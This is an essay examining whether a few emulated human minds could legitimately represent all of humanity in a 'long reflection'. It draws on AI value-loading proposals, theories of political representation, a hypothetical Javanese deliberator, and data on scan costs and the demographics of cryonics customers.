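# Whether a few emulated deliberators can represent all of humanity

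## What it would mean to let a few emulated people deliberate for everyone

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would record the structure of the person's brain in fine detail and build a working model from the record. This model, called an emulation, would think and act as the person would. The biological person is called the original. A few writers on artificial intelligence and the long-term future have suggested using emulations to work out what humanity ought to value and what it ought to do with a future that could be very long. The group would be small, starting with one person in some versions and ten or more in others. Even if the engineers solve every technical problem, it is not obvious why the more than eight billion people who would live with the group's conclusions should accept them.

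### From a brain to a running model

Technicians first preserve the brain's tissue with chemicals so that its structure stops changing. They then cut it into extremely thin slices (or swell it in a gel) and photograph it under microscopes fine enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another. This currently destroys the brain. Software then traces each cell through the stack of images and marks its synapses to produce a wiring diagram called the connectome.

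A wiring diagram doesn't show how the cells behave, so researchers also record activity in living brains and look for rules that describe how each type of cell responds to its inputs. They also need the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken and disappear, because that is how a brain learns. A model with fixed synapses might work for a few minutes, but it couldn't form the new memories needed for a century of argument. The last step is to run the model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that a human-scale model would need roughly 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and 10 billion billion operations a second.

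The same survey distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation has to match them through the same internal causes, down to some level of biological detail. The difference matters a lot for a deliberator, which is an emulation given the task of working out what humanity should value or do in the long term. A program that had learned to reproduce everything a woman ever said about justice might do well on questions she had already met. But forty years into an argument, it would face questions nobody ever raised with her. Her old answers would be a poor guide to those, so how well the program represented her would depend on whether it contained the internal causes that produced her answers.

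As of 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues report meaningful progress toward whole-brain emulation only in small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

The problem of representation would arise as soon as emulation worked, so we can assume for the sake of argument that it does. We can also assume that the emulation starts out the same as the original person in every way that affects how they think, with the same memories, loyalties and blind spots.

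### Why anyone would give emulations this job

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity settles its values before taking irreversible steps. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord did much to popularise the idea. One motive for it is that people have been badly wrong about morality before and have no reason to think they have stopped. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) points out how recently Americans made black passengers ride at the back of the bus, and asks whether some ordinary practice today will look as bad to people in the near future.

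Reflection of this kind takes a long time, and the irreversible steps may be taken before it is finished. Emulated people could finish sooner, because a program's speed depends on its hardware and an emulation could in principle run far faster than a brain. At 1,000 times human speed, the deliberators would experience a century in about five weeks. That speed would also make it awkward to talk to anyone outside. If a person took an hour to answer a message, the deliberators would experience a wait of about six weeks, and a vote that took the world a month would seem to them to take more than eighty years.

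Operators could also stop an emulation, store its state and restart it later, which would spare the deliberators the wait and give everyone else time to catch up. And they could run any number of copies from the stored scan, so one person could work on twenty questions at once. A sceptic could also restart her several times from the same saved state to see whether she keeps reaching the same conclusion.

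Perhaps the biggest attraction is that nobody has to write human values down. Yudkowsky argues that any short list of moral principles would fail as an instruction to a powerful machine, because human psychology has hundreds of separate drives. Even if programmers transferred ten of them faithfully, the machine would not act on the others. An emulation would have all of its original's values, including those the original could never have put into words. But these are one person's values, and it is a separate claim that they are good enough for a stranger.

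### Whom each proposal would consult

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to state an exact goal for a powerful AI, which is a narrower problem than representing humanity. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) uses an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named indirect normativity, which specifies a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of specifying the values directly.

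The designers collect data about one person's brain and model that person with the simplest mathematical model that fits the data. They then define an imaginary setting in which the modelled person is safe and has unlimited time and computing power. The person deliberates and gives a verdict as a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI would act on its best estimate of what the person would decide. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog essay, compares the verdict to the number of primes below some astronomically large bound, which is exactly defined even though nobody can calculate it.

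The scheme starts with one person, but Christiano expected that person to soon create company, either copies of themselves or emulations of other people. The proposal is therefore as much about a group as an individual, though the first person chooses who joins.

Christiano did not think his proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restriction. In a later discussion thread, *What is paul-boxing?*, he wrote that other methods had mostly replaced modelling a boxed-up human. He thought the other half of the idea was probably more important, which was to learn what a person would conclude on reflection by looking at what they would actually do in a favourable environment.

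But someone has to design the favourable environment. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* mainly objects that the scheme hides moral choices inside engineering ones. For example, the designers must decide whether the model gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable, but the capacity to suffer from it is part of what lets them feel for others. The designers must also decide how many years the model runs, and their choice of whose brain to use would be extremely controversial. A faithful emulation settles some of these questions, because it includes whatever the brain includes. The designers would still have to choose the deliberators' surroundings, what they read and when they stop. They would also still have to choose whom to emulate, and if anything that choice matters more with a faithful model, because it carries over every peculiarity of the person.

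The essay's author preferred Yudkowsky's proposal because it seemed more democratic, and it does include everyone. It turns on a distinction between what a person chooses and what they want. Someone who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond does not really want box A if the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would have an AI carry this reasoning much further, for all living people together. It would work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further in one another's company. Then it would act where those wishes agree. He does not mean a headcount. A weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%, and the AI would need much wider agreement to steer the world into one particular future than to rule one out. (He had second thoughts about these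 weighting rules while writing the essay, and left them in as provisional.)

His argument for taking everyone as the base is also an argument against using any small group. He says the programmers are ordinary people with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. He then imagines al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build such a machine and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. Knowing that he will not build an AI for Islam alone, they would advise him to include the whole world, and he would advise them to do the same. Any narrower choice gives the people left out a reason to fight over who is included.

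Extrapolating the wishes of all humanity would include everyone, but nobody knows how to do it. Yudkowsky describes the central step, from a person's present mind to their extrapolated wishes, as the AI doing "something complicated", and he warned readers that he might scrap the whole idea within a year. Emulated people would not need that step, because they would change their minds the way people do, by reading, arguing and living with the results. This procedure is easy to describe, but it leaves nearly everyone out. Even Yudkowsky's version might have a place for a single representative. He considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no.

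A more recent plan starts with individuals and does not try to combine their values. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) reasons that a sped-up emulation of a person would share most of that person's aims, and proposes a way to get one without a brain scanner. He would train a program to predict what the person does next, giving it rich data from the person's brain during training. Prediction is easy when the data is fresh, because the program can nearly read the decision off the brain. The trainers then supply older and older data, so the program has to learn how the person decides. If all goes well, it ends up behaving as an emulation would.

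The emulation might instead become something smarter than the person that is only good at imitating them. Wyeth takes this danger seriously but considers it an ordinary machine learning problem that carefully chosen training data should make tractable. Assuming that emulation works means assuming he is right that the problem can be solved.

Wyeth does not claim that his emulations would represent humanity. He does not believe in "human values", and advocates only matching one machine to one human. In the discussion below the post, he talks about emulating more than ten people once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. He would select the first batches carefully, a point he and the researcher Wei Dai went on to argue about. Ten people for eight billion is one for every 800 million.

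Wyeth's stated purpose is to keep AI from killing everyone, and he is content to leave working out values until that danger has passed. The early emulations would still be best placed to do that work. One commenter objected that a flawless emulation of an amoral executive would be just as amoral, and very powerful. Wyeth replied that the other emulations would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now. That may adequately answer the safety concern, but it does not address the people who have no emulation taking part.

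Christiano's scheme would have a few people represent humanity by design, and Wyeth's would do so at least at first. Yudkowsky's would not, except for the judge it might include at the end.

### What the few would have to show

Anyone who defends such a group has to answer whether it resembles humanity when it starts, whether it still does when it finishes, and what gives it the right to bind everyone else. A group can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. An elected council might have every right to decide even if it hardly resembled its voters, and a perfect cross-section of humanity would have no authority over anyone if it were assembled in secret. Since no human emulation exists, the evidence has to come from similar cases, such as opinion surveys, citizens' assemblies and the people who now pay to have their brains preserved, and none of it applies perfectly to emulations.

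How closely the emulated deliberators resemble humanity at the start depends on who is willing to be emulated as well as on who chooses them. People who would let their brains be scanned for emulation may have different views from people who would refuse, specifically on the matters under discussion, such as death and religion.

Resemblance at the end is harder to secure because Wyeth expects an emulation to drift away from its original unless someone takes deliberate countermeasures. He thinks the emulation would have to keep studying the original just to keep understanding what that person wants. At 1,000 times human speed, the original ages five weeks while the emulation lives another century, so nearly all of the change happens in the emulation. Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation will care "at least a little bit" about its original, but that gives the original little assurance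 and a stranger none.

Changes in the deliberators' views are not a problem in themselves, since a century of reflection that changed nobody's mind would achieve little. When a commenter said that a faster copy of himself would quickly diverge from him, Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the ways their values have changed. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, because the person endorsing the change already holds the new values. Both have a point, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the deliberators had learned something or merely drifted, because the deliberators would have had a hundred years longer to think about it.

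Yudkowsky offers a rule for everyday life that bears on the deliberators' right to bind others. If a man has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out the man's deeper wishes over his protests. Yudkowsky exempts his AI from this rule, arguing that humans extrapolate one another's wishes unreliably and are too eager to interfere for other people's good. Emulated deliberators would share these flaws, so the exemption would not cover them.

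## What makes one person a representative of another

Members of parliament often vote against their constituents' wishes, and most of those constituents still regard them as their representatives. So a man's disagreement with the deliberators wouldn't by itself show that they had failed to represent him. Political theorists disagree about what else would have to be missing for representation to fail.

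Many accounts of representation start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* takes its definition from her. To represent is to "make present again", so that the views of absent citizens count in a decision. Pitkin found that people use the word in several ways, each with its own standard of success. A woman may represent a town because the town authorised her to, or because she has to answer to it afterwards. The encyclopedia groups these two as formal matters because they concern institutions rather than what she does in the job. She may also represent the town by resembling its people, as a map resembles a coastline, by symbolising it, as a flag does, or by acting for it, as a lawyer acts for a client.

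A group of emulations would struggle to get authorisation from the people it is meant to represent. A woman can consent to having her own brain scanned, but that doesn't entitle her to speak for her neighbours. In Christiano's scheme, the designers choose the first person and that person chooses the others, so whatever authority the group has comes from the designers. A worldwide vote on the group's verdict would give it some authority afterwards, but the voters still wouldn't have chosen who worked out the verdict.

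The deliberators wouldn't be accountable to the public either. Operators could switch off a deliberator who displeased them, and she would know it, but that would make her accountable only to the operators. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* describes a similar gap for unelected people who claim to speak for a public, since they aren't constrained by any choice the public has made or will make later. People can at least ignore an activist, but they couldn't ignore deliberators whose verdict a powerful AI was about to carry out.

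The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that representative democracy need not make citizens inferior to those who govern, as long as citizens keep enough control over decisions. Bistagnino (2025), in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, doubts that his account captures the back-and-forth between representatives and citizens. A closed group of emulations would fail on either view, because citizens would have no control over its decisions and no back-and-forth with it.

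A person can represent others by resembling them, by symbolising them or by acting for them, and none of these depends on an election. The organisers could make the deliberators resemble humanity at the start and measure how closely they did. The public would decide whether the deliberators symbolise humanity. Some people would never accept a program in a data centre as one of their own, and others might revere it. But dictators can also win reverence through propaganda, so reverence is poor evidence that anyone is looking after people's interests.

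Acting for others is the most promising of Pitkin's senses of representation for an unelected group, since people can act for others who did not choose them and cannot dismiss them, as parents do for infants. But Pitkin did not think good intentions were enough. On her account, a representative must act in people's interest and respond to them, and a representative who is persistently at odds with their wishes owes them a good explanation in terms of their interest. A deliberator could do this without being elected, but could also fail to do it for decades before anyone outside noticed.

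### When resemblance matters

Descriptive representation means standing for people by resembling them in traits, experience or opinions. Jane Mansbridge (1999) reports in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that most democratic theorists quickly dismiss it, often because resemblance doesn't show what a representative will do. Some evidence supports this objection. In the early 1970s, New Hampshire had more women legislators than any other American state. The job paid $200 a year, which attracted many older homemakers with little interest in a political career, and most of the women did not see themselves as acting for women.

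Mansbridge grants this but still defends descriptive representation in particular circumstances. She mainly values shared experience. A legislator who has worked on a farm is to that extent a descriptive representative of farmers, whatever he looks like. She thinks such experience improves decisions most when groups distrust each other or when an issue is new.

Mansbridge's example of distrust is the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposal to guarantee sex equality in the American constitution. In 1970 Birch Bayh, arguably the senator most sympathetic to it, suggested wording that would have made its effects clearer. The amendment's supporters distrusted him, all the more after one of his staff reportedly called them "hysterical", and they rejected the wording as too weak. Mansbridge thinks a woman senator might have persuaded them to accept it, and that the states would then very probably have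 ratified the amendment, though this is a guess about a single episode. A shared trait doesn't always make communication easier. She cites research in which black Americans were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was black, but a similar study found no such effect for women.

Voters can't choose a representative by her positions on new issues, because nobody has taken any yet. Mansbridge calls the interests at stake in such issues uncrystallised. In 1993, for example, Senator Jesse Helms attached to a bill an amendment renewing a design patent that featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to defeat the amendment. She had almost certainly never mentioned such patents in her campaign. She reacted as her black voters would have wanted because her life had been enough like theirs for her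 to notice the flag and object to it.

Almost everything the deliberators would discuss is uncrystallised in this sense. No party has a settled position on whether a person and her copy should get one vote or two, or on how much of the galaxy to leave alone. Mansbridge's argument therefore applies more strongly to the deliberators than to the legislatures she studied.

Mansbridge's argument from distrust applies less well to emulated deliberators. She holds that the deeper the gulf between a dominant group and a subordinate one, the more the subordinate group needs representatives of its own. But all the deliberators would be programs living a thousand times faster than everyone else. If people came to distrust emulations as such, adding an emulation who was Indonesian or devout could not bridge the gulf.

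She gives two further reasons for descriptive representation that are less about the quality of decisions. If a society once treated a group as unfit to rule, seeing its members rule changes what everyone assumes about them. It also makes the group's members more willing to accept the system. Both effects depend on people seeing their representatives, so emulations deliberating in private would produce little of either, but excluding Africans would still signal who gets to decide the future.

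### Which traits would have to match

A trait matters to representation when it bears on the decision. Critics of descriptive representation used to ask whether left-handers and redheads should have representatives too, and Mansbridge replies that left-handers' perspectives belong in a discussion of surgical instruments. When the decision is what humanity should value, it is hard to find many irrelevant traits. Faith, parenthood, poverty, illness and having lived through a war all matter. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations, and a group of ten people can include at most ten of them.

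If the organisers chose deliberators only for their opinions, they could match only the opinions people hold now, on questions somebody has thought to ask. A survey of Illinois voters in 1992 would not have included design patents. The experiences that shape people's reactions are a better guide to a century of unforeseen questions, though nobody can be sure beforehand which experiences those are. Mansbridge (2023), in *Contingent Yes Revisited*, still holds that which descriptive representative is preferable depends on the context. Voters can replace legislators as issues change, but the deliberators would keep the backgrounds they arrived with.

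Mansbridge argues that a group often needs more than one representative. One person can in theory introduce a perspective to a discussion, but members of a minority often need company before they will voice an unpopular view, and they need enough people to cover the committees where much of the work happens. Most importantly, members of every group disagree with one another. William Gray declined to back the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa. Mansbridge thinks Congress represented black Americans better with both men than it would have with only one. Copies of a single emulation could staff every committee, but they would bring only one person's side of the group's disagreements.

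Mansbridge thinks the selection of a deliberating body should work to some degree against views that are useless or harmful to society as a whole, rather than reproduce every view. That is sensible for a legislature, which can rely on some shared understanding of harm. But the organisers of a long reflection would have to decide which moral views were harmful before the deliberators began, and that is a large part of what they want the deliberators to find out.

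A deliberator who shares the background of the people they represent could still be lazy or cruel. Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, extends her case to social class but warns that matching traits can draw attention to legislators' backgrounds and away from whether they are able and willing to govern well.

### Trustees whom nobody can instruct

A trustee uses her own judgement for other people's good and does not take orders from them. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of this in 1774, in a speech to the Bristol voters who had just elected him to Parliament. The city's other new member had accepted that voters could instruct him, but Burke refused. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he called Parliament "a deliberative assembly of one nation". He thought its members owed their voters an honest judgement even when the voters disagreed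 with it. He saw no sense in having some men hear the arguments while others, perhaps three hundred miles away, made the decision.

Emulated deliberators would be separated from their neighbours by time. Even if operators paused a deliberator until her neighbours replied, the neighbours would be giving instructions about arguments they hadn't heard. So a deliberator would have to be some sort of trustee.

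Andrew Rehfeld (2009), in *Representation Rethought*, argues that the usual contrast between trustees and delegates, who follow instructions, merges three separate questions: whether the representative seeks the good of everyone or of one part, whether she relies on her own judgement or her constituents', and how much she responds to the threat of sanctions. Each can vary independently, which makes eight types of representative instead of two. Burke sought the good of the whole nation, trusted his own judgement and did not let the threat of losing his seat decide his votes. The speed of emulated deliberators pushes them towards only one of these traits, relying on their own judgement. It doesn't make them impartial, and an emulation could spend a century working for her own country at everyone else's expense.

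Burke could lose his seat. Many Bristol voters disliked his support for freer trade with Ireland and looser laws against Catholics, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election because he expected to lose.

The law has long dealt with trustees whose beneficiaries cannot instruct them, such as babies. A document states whose interests the trustee must serve. She has to keep accounts, she may not profit from her position without permission, and a court can remove her. The deliberators would need similar safeguards, most of which would be hard to provide. A court working at human speed could not read everything ten people had argued over for a century. The deliberators would also have a conflict of interest, because many of their decisions about the future would affect emulations like themselves. They might have to decide how much computing power emulations deserve, or whether anyone may switch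 them off.

*A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge 2009) describes a less legalistic approach, in which constituents choose someone who shares their objectives and then don't rely on monitoring or punishing her. Accountability usually means that she explains her reasons to them or discusses those reasons with them. This suits deliberators better than threats do, since they could send out a full account of their reasoning every few weeks. But most of the safety in this model comes from the initial choice. If the operators make that choice, the deliberators will share the operators' objectives.

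Even an honest trustee has to know what she is supposed to promote. As Pitkin reads him, Burke represented interests, which he took to be objective and not attached to particular people. On this view, a capable man could work out the interest of trade without asking any traders. If the good of humanity is like that, the deliberators need little input from the public. But if it depends partly on what people care about, the deliberators will be guessing about billions of people they have not consulted. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, and the deliberators would probably have to consider the question themselves, so it would be awkward for their authority to depend on the answer.

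### Speaking for people who never chose you

*Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) describes four ways American legislators represent the public. In the traditional form, promissory representation, a candidate makes promises and voters judge whether she kept them. A deliberator could promise to be diligent, but if she promised her conclusions there would be nothing left to deliberate about. In anticipatory representation, a legislator does what she thinks voters will approve of at the next election, but the deliberators wouldn't face one.

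Gyroscopic representation fits emulated deliberators better. The legislator relies on her own principles and common sense, and holds her course like a gyroscope. In 1981 Mansbridge asked a rural legislator in Illinois how he knew what his constituents thought of the Equal Rights Amendment. He said they felt as he did because they had grown up and worked the same way. Mansbridge argues that when a representative's traits fit her voters' interests closely enough, she will support the policies they would choose with more knowledge and more time to reflect. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out something close to this for everyone. But the legislator lived among his constituents, and voters had chosen him. Mansbridge accepts that such a representative may never answer to anyone after the election, provided that voters could learn enough beforehand to choose well. An emulation would have had the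 same upbringing as her neighbours but would then have lived through a century they did not share, and they would not have chosen her.

A surrogate representative speaks for people who share the representative's concerns but had no part in the choice of representative. Black Texans well outside Mickey Leland's congressional district treated him as their congressman, and Barney Frank, who was openly gay, spoke for gay and lesbian Americans far from his Massachusetts voters. A deliberator would be in much the same position. If a group of ten included a Muslim woman from Java, Muslims in Morocco and Nigeria would look to her on questions of faith, despite speaking other languages, and rice growers in Vietnam might look to her on questions about land. She would have no geographic constituency, so shared concerns would be her main connection to the people she represented.

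Mansbridge judges surrogate representatives by the balance of the whole assembly. Under promissory representation, an observer can judge a single legislator by whether she kept her promises to her voters. That test does not apply to a Moroccan represented by a Javanese deliberator, because he did not vote for her and she made him no promises. He can reasonably ask whether someone in the room understands his concern and argues for it well. Where interests conflict, he can also ask whether people like him have a fair share of the votes. About a quarter of the world's people are Muslim, so by that standard a panel of ten should include one or two Muslims besides the Javanese woman.

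Burke had a similar idea, called virtual representation. It concerned fixed interests and the wisdom to see them, and Mansbridge points out that Burke did not consider how many representatives each interest should have. He did acknowledge in a 1792 letter that virtual representation would not last unless it had "a substratum in the actual", meaning some real connection between members and the people they spoke for. Leland and Frank had voters who could dismiss them, and they represented other people in addition to those voters. Every member of a group of emulations would be a surrogate with no voters.

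### A farmer who changes her mind

Suppose the Javanese woman is called Sri. She grew rice until she was fifty, when engineers scanned her. Like most Indonesians, she believed that nobody can be a good person without believing in God. Sixty subjective years later she is still a devout Muslim but no longer believes this, largely because the kindest person she knows is a fellow deliberator, a Czech atheist. Only about three weeks have passed in Java. The group is about to recommend whether future communities may raise children without religion, so her change of mind may affect the outcome.

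She is now a weaker descriptive representative of Javanese farmers. She still remembers planting by hand, bad harvests and Friday prayers, and she still resembles other farmers on questions where those experiences matter. But she no longer shares their opinion on this question, and she has spent more years deliberating than she spent in the village.

Sri's defender could say that she reacted as her neighbours would have if they had known the Czech for sixty years, and so represents what they would think on reflection. That may be true, but restarting her from the stored scan would only show how reliably she reaches this view. The operators would have to emulate some of her neighbours to find out whether they would reach it too.

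She has changed her views, so people who relied on her as a gyroscopic representative to keep them would have reason to complain. They would have less reason if the village had also taught her to judge people by how they treat others, and she had changed her views by following that principle to its conclusion.

A trustee may change her mind, so under the trustee model Sri's new opinion doesn't count against her, but her reason for changing it might. If her neighbours believe that atheists cannot be good because they expect atheists to lie and cheat, then Sri has learned something about atheists that she can explain in terms her neighbours would recognise. She still represents them, much as Burke represented Bristol when he defended Catholics. But some of her neighbours may hold that goodness is obedience to God, so an atheist's kindness is no evidence of goodness. If Sri has given up that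 belief, she has replaced their standard of what is good with her own. Her claim to serve their good then depends on a standard they reject, and unless there is a truth about goodness that she has got right, she is no longer their trustee on this question.

Sri might win her neighbours over by explaining herself. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* raises the difficulty that voters' preferences cannot be an independent test of politicians who helped to shape them. If Sri's neighbours came to agree with her after hearing only her side, their agreement would be weak evidence that she had represented them all along. The evidence would be better if they had also heard from someone who still held the old belief.

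Under the surrogate model, Sri's views matter less than the views of the rest of the group. If a Nigerian deliberator still argues sincerely that goodness requires faith, the group can represent Sri's compatriots on this question even though she no longer does. If she was the only one who held the belief, they have lost their advocate. If several deliberators held it and all of them gave it up after a fair hearing, the group has worked properly as a place for discussion, but when it votes, the billions of people who still hold the belief will have nobody voting for them. Sri's seat is also harder to fill than a legislator's. The operators could restart her from her stored scan, and this earlier Sri would defend the old belief with complete conviction, but she might give it up again after getting to know the Czech deliberator.

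## Who would be scanned first

Sri could join the group only if somebody paid to scan her brain. The first scans will cost far more than a village in Java could raise, so money will limit who takes part before anyone considers who is wise or typical. Many people would also refuse a scan even if it were free, which will limit the group further.

### What a scan would cost

The most expensive part of mapping a brain's wiring is checking the map. Tracing software sometimes cuts one neuron in two or joins two into one, and people have to check the images and correct these errors. The first complete map of a roundworm's wiring, published in 1986, cost about $16,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost per neuron will fall steeply from today's level, towards $1 by 2030. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay that draws on the same research, Schons gives about $100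 per neuron for a fruit fly and about $1,000 per neuron for a rodent for the checking alone.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so multiplying the price per neuron by that number gives the price of scanning a whole brain. More people could pay as that price fell. The last column is a rough guess at who has that much money.

| Cost per neuron | Cost of one human wiring map | Who could pay |
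|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $86 trillion | Nobody |
| $1 | $86 billion | The richest states, a handful of firms, one or two dozen individuals |
| 12 cents | $10 billion | Many states, a few hundred firms, a few hundred individuals |
| 1 cent | $860 million | Nearly all states, thousands of firms, a few thousand individuals |
| 0.001 cents | $860,000 | Tens of millions of people, mostly in rich countries |

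Zanichelli and colleagues put the budget threshold for a human wiring map at $100 billion, close to the figure in the $1 row. The United States or China could fund that from one year's budget, and a few technology firms could cover it with about a year's profit. Even the richest individuals would have to sell a large part of what they own to pay for it.

The cost of mapping a human brain depends heavily on whether software can take over the checking. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces the human work about eightyfold. If the cost of mapping a rodent neuron fell in proportion, it would drop from $1,000 to about $12. At that rate, mapping a human brain would still cost about $1 trillion.

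Mapping the wiring is only part of the cost, because the modellers also need recordings of living brain activity. Schons's optimistic guess is that the first convincing human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, but he says it could easily cost ten times more and arrive 20 to 50 years later. The deliberators would then depend on a rich sponsor to pay for running them for as long as they deliberated. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai used 14,000 graphics processors to run a crude model with as many neurons as a human brain, at 1/120 of natural speed. Deliberators living at 1,000 times human speed would need a system 120,000 times faster, even without any extra biological detail.

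Whoever pays for a scan could have someone else scanned. A government might choose a loyal scientist, and a firm might prefer someone whose work it could sell many times over by running copies. A billionaire might choose himself, but he would probably wait until he was dying, because the scan destroys the brain. At these prices, even the designers in Christiano's scheme would answer to their funders.

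Schons expects the first human map to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions, mainly because the first project has to buy the microscopes. Whoever paid for the first map would own the microscopes and could decide who was scanned next, so the lower price wouldn't automatically open the process to others. Very few people are close to such decisions today. Zanichelli and colleagues write that everyone in the world who works specifically on brain emulation could fit in a single workshop room.

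Schons also expects the first human models to be generic, because researchers will probably have to combine data from many brains to get enough. Nobody could say that such a model had lived a life like theirs. His cost estimates exclude the cost of preserving an individual's personality, so a deliberator like Sri would cost more than the table's estimates.

### The people who already pay for preservation

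Nobody can yet volunteer to become an emulation. The nearest equivalent is arranging for a company to preserve one's brain or whole body after legal death, in the hope that future technology will restore it. The usual method is cryonics, or storage at very low temperatures. Some customers expect doctors to repair the tissue, and others expect engineers to reconstruct the mind on a computer.

These customers could also be among the first people scanned. Scanning would kill a living volunteer, whereas preserved customers are already legally dead and have agreed to some kind of revival. They would be an obvious place to start if their brains are intact enough to scan, but their consent to revival doesn't cover settling humanity's values.

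Few people have arranged to be cryopreserved. In *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021) count about 400 people already preserved and about 3,100 living people with legal and financial arrangements, or roughly one living person in 2.6 million. Alcor, one of the two main American providers, had 1,397 members and 189 preserved patients at the end of 2021. The other, the Cryonics Institute, gained 5 members in 1997 and 41 in 1999, an increase it attributes to launching its first website. It gained 111 in 2016. At least a fifth of members who pay yearly let their membership lapse.

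Nearly all of Alcor's members live in rich countries. *Membership Statistics* (2022), from Alcor's magazine, lists 203 members outside the mainland United States, when the organisation had 1,384 cryopreservation members. Canada had 75 of them and Britain 42. The list shows no members in mainland China, India, Indonesia or any African country, which together have more than half of the world's people.

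Preservation costs between about $25,000 and $300,000, depending on the provider and the package. Alcor's *FAQ* explains that members most often cover it with life insurance, which a healthy young person can buy in instalments without being rich. Older applicants pay more, and illness can make them uninsurable. This favours people who are healthy, plan decades ahead and live where insurers will write such a policy. If scanning ever cost this little, insurance could widen the pool in the same way, but it would leave out many of the same people.

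Most cryonicists are men. Alcor had 134 male and 47 female patients at the end of 2020, so 74% were men. The Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists* summarises a 2022 survey by Max Marty of 244 people, about 85% of whom were men. The respondents' average age was 43, only 37% were married, and about a quarter had children. Computer science accounted for 31% of their degrees. Libertarians made up about 31% of respondents. Progressives and social democrats were almost as numerous, and there were very few conservatives. More than half of respondents were atheists. The summary gives inconsistent figures for the share who were religious, ranging from about a tenth to a quarter.

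Marty found his respondents mostly through online cryonics communities. *Great Cryonics Survey of 2022* (2022), his invitation on the web forum LessWrong, was also open to people who had decided to sign up but hadn't yet done so, and only about 55% of the final sample had fully signed up. The respondents had chosen cryonics and then chosen to answer the survey. People who spend time on cryonics forums may well be younger and more often male than other members. Alcor's count of its patients includes everyone it has preserved, so it is better evidence about sex than the survey, though some of those patients signed up decades ago.

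Surveys of two related internet communities found similar patterns. *Interest in biostasis much more than you wanted to know* reports that, in a 2021 survey of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, interest in preservation was higher among younger people, non-religious people, men, transgender women and people who work with computers. According to the page for the *ACX 2021 survey*, the choice of blog biases every result. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* likewise found less interest among religious respondents and Republicans. People who worked in biology and neuroscience were also less interested, possibly because they thought the evidence for cryonics was poor.

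If the organisers drew ten deliberators at random from people like Marty's respondents, there would be about a one-in-five chance that all ten were men (0.85 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.20). A typical group would have two or three parents and five or six atheists, and probably no farmers. It might still be good at some of the work, since about two-thirds of the respondents had a strong interest in philosophy and many said they cared almost as much about themselves centuries from now as about themselves today. The group would also bring particular worries to the discussion, because the respondents ranked advanced AI, nuclear war and biotechnology well above social or economic collapse as threats.

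They might also start with a view about their own status. When asked about scientists who claim to have simulated worm brains that feel pain, about half of the respondents to Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* found the idea highly or completely convincing. A group deciding what society owes to emulations should include people who doubt that emulations feel anything, but those people have little reason to be emulated.

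### Who approves of uploading

Preservation customers are too few to reveal much about everyone else. To learn what ordinary people think, psychologists have told participants a story in which a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each one to a computer. His body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "The scientist should be punished for what he did" on a scale from 1 to 7.

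Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, ran four studies with 952 people in total. They recruited 268 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They then set up a desk in a public library in Espoo, Finland, and tested 160 visitors in one study and 221 in another. For the last study, they emailed student associations and recruited 303 Finnish students.

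In all four studies, people who cared more about purity condemned uploading more. Caring about purity means judging acts partly by whether they seem degrading or unclean. Among the Americans, each extra point on the seven-point purity scale went with about a quarter of a point more disapproval, so people at opposite ends of the scale would differ by about 1.5 points. Science fiction fans approved more in all four studies. The last two studies also measured sexual disgust, asking people how they would feel about things like overhearing strangers having sex. Those who were more easily disgusted approved less, by about 0.2 points for each point on the scale. The final model explained only about 20% of the variation among the Americans and 9% among the students.

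In one of the library studies, the scientist's mind moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and the destination made no detectable difference. People seem to object to moving a mind at all, so better hardware probably wouldn't reassure them.

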